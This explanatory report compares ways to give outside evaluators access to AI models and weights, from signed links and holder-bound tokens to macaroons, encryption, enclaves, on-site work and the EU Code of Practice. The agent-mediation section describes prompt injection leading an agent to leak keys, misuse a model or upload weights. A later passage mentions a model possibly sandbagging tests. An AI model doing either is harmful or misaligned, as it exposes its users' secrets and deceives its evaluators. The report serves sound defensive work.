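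If the server requires a login after someone opens the link, the link only identifies the file. The leader can still forward it to the statistician, but the statistician can't download anything until the developer adds her to the access list. Access brokers and Hugging Face's gated models use this check, and Microsoft is previewing it on Azure with links restricted to one named user. S3 presigned URLs have no equivalent.

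The developer can also require a second factor, such as a code from a phone, but an attacker can collect the code through a fake login page and immediately use it on the real site. A hardware security key resists this attack because its response works only for the website that requested it.

The cookie or access token issued after a login is usually a bearer secret, so a thief who copies it can skip the login, including the second factor.

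### DPoP: a signature on every request

A holder-bound token closes that gap because it works only if the sender proves possession of a private key. The private key makes signatures, which anyone with the matching public key can check but not forge. Two internet standards describe such tokens for OAuth, a widely used system for issuing access tokens to programs.

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, put a new signature on every request. For a researcher testing `heron-4-preview`, it would work like this:

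1. Her program creates a key pair and keeps the private key on her computer.
2. The program asks the developer's token server for an access token and signs that request with the private key. She still has to show that she may have a token, for example by logging in, because DPoP does not identify her.
3. The server issues a token that is valid only with her key. It can do this by writing a hash of the public key into the token.
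4. For each question to the model, the program signs a short statement, called a proof, and sends it with the token.

Here is an invented proof, with plain labels instead of the standard's abbreviations:

```
public key     l3Vt...9KsA
proof number   q7Lm2xV9cR4tB8nW
method         POST
address        https://api.example-lab.com/v1/generate
time           2026-10-14T02:10:33Z
token hash     fUHy...x7Qo
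server value   Zk81...pT
signature      2-Gx...T3Lg
```

The server accepts the request only if every part passes.

| Part of the proof | What the server checks | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Public key and signature | The signature fits the key, and the token belongs to that key | A thief signing with a different key |
| Method and address | Both match the request | Use of the proof at another address |
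| Time | The proof is seconds or minutes old | Use of a proof from an old log |
| Proof number | The server has not seen it before | Sending the same proof twice |
| Token hash | It matches the token in the request | Use of the proof with another token |
| Server value | The server issued it recently | Use of proofs made long in advance |

The server value is optional, and servers may skip the check for repeated proof numbers. That check is hard to enforce when several servers answer at one address without sharing records.

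A thief who finds only the token in a notebook can't make a valid proof, but one who also has an unused proof can use it for a short time. The proof does not cover the body of the request, which contains the model's name and the question, so the thief could change both. Fett and colleagues require an encrypted connection, which should keep outsiders from intercepting a proof, and they let developers add more of the request to the signed statement.

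### Certificate-bound tokens

*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020) builds the check into the encrypted connection. When a researcher's program opens an `https` address, it and the server first exchange messages to set up the encryption. The server normally sends a certificate, a file containing its public key, and proves that it has the private key. In mutual TLS, the program also sends a certificate and signs a record of these messages.

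The token server writes a SHA-256 hash of the intended holder's certificate into the token. When the holder queries the model, the developer's server hashes the certificate used for the connection and rejects the request if the two hashes differ. A thief can copy both the token and the certificate, but can't sign the handshake for a new connection without the holder's private key. The model's name and the question are sent over the same connection, so the thief can't alter them on the way.

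The researcher can make the certificate herself, without paying a certificate authority. Mutual TLS suits programs better than browsers, which tend to interrupt users with a window for choosing a certificate. If a separate machine handles encryption for the model server, it must pass on the certificate details securely, which complicates the developer's network. When the researcher replaces her certificate, she needs a new token.

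Amazon's and Microsoft's ordinary signed links do not check for either kind of proof, but a developer can have its access broker require a holder-bound token before issuing a short-lived signed link.

### A compromised computer or a willing holder

If the private key is stored in an ordinary file, an intruder with malware on the researcher's computer can copy it and use it elsewhere. A security chip that never releases the key prevents this, but the malware can still use the chip to sign requests while the computer is online. The intruder then loses access to an endpoint when the researcher switches the computer off, but one long session is enough to copy a whole checkpoint of weights.

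The holder can also prepare proofs for someone else. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who makes future-dated proofs on a work computer and copies them to another machine. A tester with a two-week token could make 20,160 proofs, one for each minute, and give them to a friend along with the token. The optional server value prevents this because the tester can't predict it. If the server changes the value every few minutes, the friend's proofs soon become useless.

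Even with the server value, a tester can still relay other people's questions. The artists who opened Sora to the public could have run their page with a holder-bound token, as long as the page could reach a computer that held the key.

### Macaroons: tokens that holders can narrow

Evaluators sometimes have a good reason to share access. Suppose Team B has a token that gives it access to two models until the end of 18 October, and it wants a contractor to test one of them on 14 October. If the token is an ordinary API key, the team leader must either ask the developer for another key or give the contractor the same access as the team.

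Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed a token that any holder can restrict further without contacting the server. They call each restriction a caveat. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of caveats and one signature. The signature comes from a chain of HMACs, in which each result becomes the key for the next:

```
s0 = HMAC(root key, "id: team-b-7731")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "model is heron-3-preview or heron-4-preview")
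s2 = HMAC(s1, "time is before 19 October, 00:00")

s3 = HMAC(s2, "model is heron-4-preview")
s4 = HMAC(s3, "time is before 15 October, 00:00")
```

The developer computes the first three lines and gives Team B the text with the signature *s2*. On the morning of 14 October, the leader adds two caveats, computes *s3* and *s4*, and sends the contractor the longer text with *s4* as the only signature. When the contractor queries the model, the server recomputes the chain from its root key, compares the result with *s4* and checks that every caveat holds.

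The contractor can't remove the midnight deadline because a token without it would need the signature *s3*, and nobody can compute *s3* from *s4*. Changing "15 October" to "16 October" would also make the signature invalid. The contractor could add "time is before 1 November", but this would have no effect because the earlier deadline still applies. The contractor can narrow the token again for an assistant by adding "time is before 14 October, 12:00".

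The team needs only a short script, and the computation takes little time. In the researchers' Python prototype, adding a caveat took about 55 microseconds and checking a macaroon took about 96.

A macaroon is still a bearer token, as López-Alt notes in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (2013), a formal study of the design. If the contractor's copy leaks at noon, a stranger can use `heron-4-preview` until midnight. The leader can reduce this risk by adding a caveat that restricts the macaroon to the contractor's network address. Birgisson and colleagues also describe a caveat that requires a signature from a particular private key, which would tie the macaroon to its holder.

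A caveat can also require approval from another service. For example, the developer could require fresh confirmation that the user has logged in at Team B's university. The user's program gets a second, short-lived macaroon from the university and sends both macaroons to the developer. The developer doesn't need to run accounts for the team, and the university can cut off a researcher by refusing the next confirmation. Without such a caveat, the developer may never learn about the contractor.

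Adoption is the main obstacle for macaroons. The developer's server has to be able to interpret every caveat, and only a server with the root key can check the signature. In slides for a talk, Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons and calls the best-known software library "quirky". Neither S3's presigned URLs nor Azure's SAS links let a holder add restrictions.

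### Encrypting the weights for each recipient

Encryption limits what a stranger gains from a link that works. For the 400 GB checkpoint, the developer could do the following:

1. Each team creates a key pair and sends the developer its public key. The developer confirms the key by phone, in case an impostor sent it.
2. The developer makes a random 32-byte file key for each team and encrypts a separate copy of the 100 files with it.
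3. The developer encrypts each file key with that team's public key and stores the result beside the files.
4. The team downloads everything, recovers the file key with its private key and decrypts the weights.

A stranger with Team B's link can download all 400 GB but gets only ciphertext, which is unreadable without the key. The storage service's own encryption would not stop the stranger from reading the file, because the service decrypts it before sending it to anyone with a valid link.

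To save space, the developer could store one encrypted copy of the weights and encrypt its file key separately for each of the three teams. But if Team A leaked the file key, a stranger with Team B's link could read the weights. Developers who watermark each team's copy differently need separate files anyway.

The stranger may keep the ciphertext and wait for Team B's private key to leak. The team can guard against this by creating a key pair for this one transfer and deleting the private key and the file key afterwards.

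Encryption also doesn't show who made a file. Anyone who has Team B's public key and a link with write permission can replace the developer's model with a malicious one encrypted for the team. To detect this, the team needs a list of file hashes from the developer, either signed or sent through a separate channel.

Encryption stops protecting the weights once the team decrypts them, since a team member or malware on the team's computer can then copy them. The developer can't withdraw the file key after sending it, but can wait to send it until the team confirms that the download has finished. If the link leaks before then, nobody can read the files, and the developer can start again with a new key.

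Any storage service can hold encrypted files, and ordinary download tools can fetch them. The team needs a decryption program such as GnuPG or age, both free. At 1 GB a second, decrypting the checkpoint takes about seven minutes.

### Keeping the secret away from an AI agent

An AI agent can leak any secret in its context. Mediation avoids this by giving the secret to a separate program, which makes the authenticated request and returns only the result.

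Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, built a prototype of such a program in April 2026. They call it a broker, but it runs on the user's machine and uses the secret itself, unlike an access broker that hands out links. If Team B's agent wanted to query `heron-4-preview`, it would go through these steps:

1. The agent opens a session. The broker learns from the operating system which process is calling, so it doesn't rely on the agent's own claim.
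2. The agent asks for permission to do something specific, such as sending POST requests to `/v1/generate` at `api.example-lab.com`.
3. The broker checks its policy and may ask for further approval. If it agrees, it returns a handle, a label that works only in that session.
4. The agent sends the handle with its question. The broker checks the expiry, the number of calls, the address and the format of the question, and refuses repeated messages.
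5. The broker adds the API key, sends the request, removes any credentials from the reply and gives it to the agent. It also records the event in a log that is hard to alter unnoticed.

An attacker who tricks the agent into revealing its context gets the handle, which is useless on another computer. CapSeal can also run commands on a remote machine over SSH, a standard method of remote login, without giving the agent the login key.

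The researchers compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent the secret directly. They scripted attempts to extract the secret and to use it at a forbidden address or for a forbidden command.

| Test | Two systems with direct secrets | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| API key leaked | 100% in both | 0% |
| SSH key leaked | 0% in both | 0% |
| Forbidden use succeeded | 0% in both | 0% |
| Legitimate task completed | 100% in both | 100% |

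Only the API key result favours CapSeal. The other systems also prevented every forbidden use, so the test of forbidden uses can't show whether CapSeal's restrictions help. The 100 per cent leak rate comes from fixed scripts, so it is little evidence of how often a real agent would reveal its key. CapSeal's design is a more convincing argument for it, because the agent never receives the key and so can't repeat it.

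Mediation added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to an ordinary web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command, far less than a language model takes to answer.

Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker does not have full control of the computer, because such an attacker could read the key from the broker's memory. Mediation also can't stop harmful requests that the policy allows. If the agent may ask the model any question, a hidden instruction can make it ask the attacker's question and send the answer elsewhere. An agent that can read downloaded weights can upload them without seeing the link.

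### The cost to a team of four

A small team may have no security engineer, so setup time and compatible tools can decide which method it uses.

| Method | Work for the team | S3 and Azure signed links | Command-line download tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passcode | One phone call | Not supported | Need a script to submit the passcode |
| Known network | Finding the address range; using a VPN from home | Supported | Work unchanged |
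| Login | Four accounts | Azure only, in preview | Need an access token |
| DPoP | Installing or writing a program that signs each request | Not supported | Need extra software |
| Certificate | Making certificates and protecting their keys | Not supported | curl and Wget can send a certificate |
| Macaroon | A short script for adding caveats | Not supported | Can send it like any other token |
| Encryption | A key pair and a decryption program | Work with any file | Work unchanged; decryption is separate |
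| Mediation | Installing and maintaining a broker | Need a broker that can use them | The broker must run or replace them |

The developer can take over most of this work by supplying one program that logs in, signs requests and decrypts files. The team then has to trust the program and get permission to install it on the university's cluster, which could easily take a day or two of a two-week test.

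## When is a bearer link good enough for outside access to AI models?

Web designers disagreed about bearer links long before AI developers used them to share models. Some thought nobody should rely on a secret address, while others thought one could be safer than a password. Each argument is stronger for some kinds of model access than for others.

### The 2014 dispute over secret addresses

In February 2014 the W3C published the first public draft of Tennison's guide to capability URLs. Mendelsohn (2014) responded that June in *Comments on "Good Practices for Capability URLs" FPWD*. He objected to encouraging such links because "the Web is not in general designed to preserve such URL secrecy". He accepted that relying on a secret address is sometimes a reasonable risk, but feared that if the practice spread, people would demand that browsers, proxies and logging software keep addresses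 confidential, which web standards did not require.

Mendelsohn compared web addresses with Unix file handles. When a program opens a file, Unix gives it a handle, a number the program uses to read the file. Unix controls which programs hold each handle, so a program can't gain access to the file just by copying the number. A web address is ordinary text that anyone can copy.

Meijer (2014) replied that developers could fix the problems with capability URLs, mainly by putting the secret in the URL fragment, as the web-key proposal recommends. He thought passwords, cookies and access lists had worse problems that nobody could fix, and saw several reasons to make capability URLs the default. He conceded that any system based on secret strings is significantly less secure than one in which software controls who holds each capability.

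Rees (2014) thought it was pointless to debate whether websites should use secret addresses. The same group had argued about it in 2009 and 2010 without reaching agreement, while websites went on using them because they were less trouble than accounts. "Saying 'don't do it' will have absolutely no effect," he wrote. He thought it might be more useful to explain the risks and the conditions under which a link is safe.

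Defenders of capabilities also argue that people share access whether or not a system lets them. An employee who can't give a colleague a link to one document may lend the colleague her password, which opens everything in her account. A link to that document alone would be safer.

### Do these arguments hold for models?

Mendelsohn's objection is weaker for endpoints than for weights. A program can send an API key in a separate part of the request, so the endpoint's address doesn't need to be secret. The key can still leak through code or notebooks, but the developer can then cancel it.

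Meijer's fix does not work for Amazon's and Microsoft's signed links to weight files, because the server has to receive the signature. His best answer to Mendelsohn therefore fails for files that a developer can't recall once they leak.

The argument about sharing is strongest for endpoints. Suppose Team B's leader has an account that gives access to two models, stores the team's results and can create new keys. The statistician needs one of the models for an afternoon.

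| What the leader gives the statistician | What a stranger could use after a leak | What the developer would have to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Her password | Both models, the saved results and any new keys | Her account and every key made from it |
| A key for one model that expires at 18:00 | One model until 18:00 | One key |
| Nothing; the developer opens an account for the statistician | One model, if the statistician's login leaks | One account |

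A separate account is best if the developer can open it within an hour. If approval takes three days, the leader will be tempted to lend her password. A key that she can create herself would be safer than sharing the password. Requiring a physical security key at login makes it harder to lend the account.

The leader can't offer equally narrow permission for weights. The statistician needs every file to run the model, and if she can read the files, she can copy them. The leader would do better to let her use the model on the team's computer, which avoids creating another copy.

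### Accounts that close themselves

Charnock and colleagues suggest that AI developers borrow controls that other industries use for outside auditors. One is a temporary account with least privilege, which closes automatically. The developer could set one up like this for a researcher in Team B:

```
account      evaluator-b3
person       one named researcher
may use      heron-4-preview
may not      create keys or see other teams' results
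sign-in      password and physical security key
closes       27 November 2026, 18:00
```

The account closes automatically, so someone has to decide to extend it if the test overruns. Charnock and colleagues also recommend separating duties. For example, one person could approve an account and another create it, so that a careless or dishonest employee can't admit an outsider alone.

### Internals without the weights

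An account like this can also give its holder an interface to the model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues call this arrangement structured access.

Suppose Team B wants the activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. It sends 1,000 questions, each 500 word fragments long, and asks for the activations from one layer. If that layer produces 8,192 numbers for each fragment, and each number takes two bytes, the reply is about 8.2 GB.

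A developer might limit how much data the interface can send, in case someone finds a way to extract the weights through it. At 1 GB a day, extracting 400 GB of raw weights would take 400 days. But Team B would have to wait more than eight days for its activations, most of a two-week test.

The developer could run the team's analysis program beside the model and return one score for each question, so the reply would be a few kilobytes. The team would have to send the program in advance and trust the developer to run it unaltered.

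### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is an isolated area of a computer whose memory other programs, including the operating system, cannot read. The hardware can also sign a statement about which program is running inside. An evaluation could work as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluators agree on a test program, and both inspect it.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the hardware signs a hash of it.
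3. Both sides check the hash. The developer then releases the key to the encrypted weights, and the evaluators release the key to their encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test and returns only the results that both sides agreed to release.

If the enclave works as intended, the evaluators cannot copy the weights and the developer cannot read the questions. The program can also include a hash of the weights in its results, which lets the evaluators check later whether the developer released the model they tested. They cannot check this with an ordinary endpoint, because they see only the answers and the model's name.

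Enclaves are not yet a practical replacement for a key. According to Charnock and colleagues, both sides still have to be online at the same time, and such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them at scale.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts which work would do most for AI security. Protecting weights and other components with enclaves ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI developers. This is more of a reason to doubt the high ranking of audits than the ranking of enclaves. The ranking shows what the experts want people to build, and is not evidence that it already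 works well.

### Work on the developer's premises

Evaluators can also visit the developer and use its computers. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries take with visitors, such as document review rooms, escorts and personnel screening. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of an audit team, on site and under a restrictive confidentiality agreement.

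On-site work gives the developer the most control over copying, since visitors do not need to take files or keys away. It suits a short inspection of safety filters or internal records better than a month of automated testing, because visitors have to travel and may not be able to install their own tools.

### What evaluators gain and lose

More secure methods can give evaluators the deeper access they often need. In its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3, METR warned that its tests were "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning o3 could have done badly on purpose without METR noticing. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which cites this evaluation, argues that detecting sandbagging would have required access to the model's internal reasoning. A developer that protects a model only by restricting what evaluators can see may therefore get a less reliable test.

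For evaluators, the main drawback of the extra security is lost time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Spending two days setting up accounts and software would use up 40 per cent of a five-day test but only 10 per cent of a 20-day one. The developer can avoid most of this loss by having the evaluators practise on an older model before the test period begins.

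The developer also needs staff to run the secure systems and escort visitors. Charnock and colleagues recommend appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations.

Independence is harder to protect because evaluators working on the developer's premises depend on the company they are judging for computers, permissions and technical help. An engineer who takes three days to fix a broken interface can shorten the test without refusing anything. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can already strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They want evaluators to disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

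Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best current practice. Level 2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the paper describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. Better links would do little to make them feasible, because a holder-bound token verifies the evaluator's identity but doesn't show whether the developer is honest.

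### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed current requirements are in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers can voluntarily use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the lead drafters assumed it would apply to about five to 15 companies.

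Several of the Code's measures for unreleased weights are hard to reconcile with a bearer link, although the Code does not mention signed URLs or API keys.

| Measure in the Code | Problem with a bearer link |
|---|---|
| Keep a register of every device and location where the weights are stored | Strangers can make copies that the developer doesn't know about |
| Raise an alert when someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device | An evaluator's own computer is usually such a device |
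| Encrypt the weights in storage and transit, and store the keys in a security chip | The link alone does not control what recipients do with the file |
| Authorise each person with access to the weights, require multi-factor authentication, and review this at least every six months | The link works without checking who is using it |
| Check the background of employees and contractors who might get access to the weights | The developer can't check someone it doesn't know about |

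The Code does not ban links outright, because a developer may replace the listed measures with others that achieve the same objectives. A broker that checks a screened recipient and issues a link to an encrypted file that expires after one minute might qualify, but an emailed link to unencrypted weights almost certainly would not. The Code mentions links only for sharing documents, such as when a developer gives the EU's AI Office its safety report through a publicly accessible link.

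The security measures apply until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. If someone steals weights that the Code covers, the developer may have to send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning about the theft.

For evaluations, the Code requires "adequate" access, including, where appropriate, access to activations and the model version with the fewest safeguards. External evaluators must have their own security procedures and agree to protect confidential information. The developer may not store or analyse their test questions and answers without express permission, which is another reason to log only metadata.

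The Code doesn't specify when evaluators need each kind of access. Charnock and colleagues interpret it as requiring at least black-box access before release, though they acknowledge that other readings are possible. They also argue that developers could already offer grey-box access safely.

### RAND's security levels and AEF-1

Under the Code, developers must explain how far their security measures align with relevant guidance, such as *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research institute RAND. The report describes five security levels, based on the attackers a developer should be able to stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. An emailed bearer link to weights would be a weak point at any level, because even an amateur who finds the link can use it.

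AEF-1 is an AI Evaluator Forum standard for external evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it sets minimum operating conditions and requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess what they are testing. It also recommends giving them relevant information such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), earlier internal test results and known weaknesses. In describing the standard, Charnock and colleagues mention no rule about how a developer should deliver a key or when it should expire.

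### Changes in late 2026

The Code's requirements matter more now because on 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. According to the Mondaq article, one set of requests covered security and independent external evaluations, so developers that received it may have had to explain how outsiders reach their models.

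The rules for evaluators are still developing. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified external evaluators should be, and the Commission later published a report on it. The Commission has also asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations", which presumably means testing from inside a company. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside AI developers. If regulators adopt these ideas, on-site access could become more common. As of early December 2026, none of these steps appears to have changed the Code's text on security or evaluator access, or to have added a rule about links.

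### Public weights

For weights that anyone may download, a developer should use an ordinary public address, because a secret would protect nothing and an expiry date would only break downloads. To avoid an exposure like Microsoft's, the developer should keep the files in a separate, read-only storage account and publish their hashes elsewhere.

The developer may still use signed links, for example to limit how much each visitor downloads. Until the release date, the same files are unreleased weights, and the developer should protect them as such.

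### Gated research weights

Some developers want to know who has their model's weights but could accept the weights becoming public. They should give each researcher a login and have a broker check it before issuing a link that lasts a few minutes. Hugging Face's gated models already provide most of this, so a small developer doesn't need to build its own system.

An emailed link that lasts a day, like Meta's for Llama, is acceptable if the developer mainly wants people to agree to a licence. It is a poor choice if the developer has refused some applicants, because an approved researcher can forward the link to one of them.

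Holder-bound tokens probably aren't worth adding here, because they wouldn't stop an approved researcher from publishing the files. Putting a different watermark in each team's copy would be more useful.

The Code is less clear about gated weights. A model that only approved researchers can download does not seem to be publicly available, so the security measures may still apply if it is one of the most advanced models. Most research models are exempt or outside the Code's scope.

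### A black-box endpoint for a pre-release model

If the developer limits a bearer token properly, it is good enough for testing a pre-release model with its normal safeguards, because customers will soon have much the same access.

For a test lasting 20 business days from 2 November 2026, the developer could give each of Team B's four researchers a key like this:

```
key         team-b-researcher-3
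opens       heron-4-preview only
networks    the university's addresses
limit       1,250 questions a day
expires     27 November 2026, 18:00
```

Together, the four researchers can ask 5,000 questions a day, or 100,000 over the test. If one key leaks and the developer cancels it two days later, the thief could have asked at most 2,500 questions, or up to 3,750 if the key's daily limit resets twice in that time. The other three researchers can keep working.

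A secret address alone would not be enough, because the developer couldn't cut off one researcher without moving everyone to a new address.

A bearer link is not good enough if the team needs a helpful-only version, because a thief might be able to do harm with a few hundred questions to such a model. The developer should instead require a login with a physical security key, or a holder-bound token if the tests run automatically. The extra day of setup is worth it, and the developer should do it before the 20 days begin.

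### Unreleased frontier weights

No bearer link is good enough for the unreleased weights of a leading model, because even the intended recipient would have a copy that the developer couldn't take back. The Code's measures also point towards keeping the weights on computers the developer controls.

Evaluators who need to examine such a model should therefore work with the weights where the developer keeps them, either through an interface or in person. The developer can use individual accounts to give evaluators access to activations and let them train the model further, and reserve on-site work for material too sensitive to send out. Enclaves could later let evaluators keep their questions private.

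A government body might insist on testing a model on its own computers so that the developer can't watch or interfere. This is reasonable, since independence is the hardest thing to secure on a developer's premises. The two sides could deliver the encrypted weights by hand to a machine that both have inspected, keep it disconnected from any network, and agree in writing on who will witness the deletion. This would take weeks to arrange, but the delay seems justified for weights this valuable.
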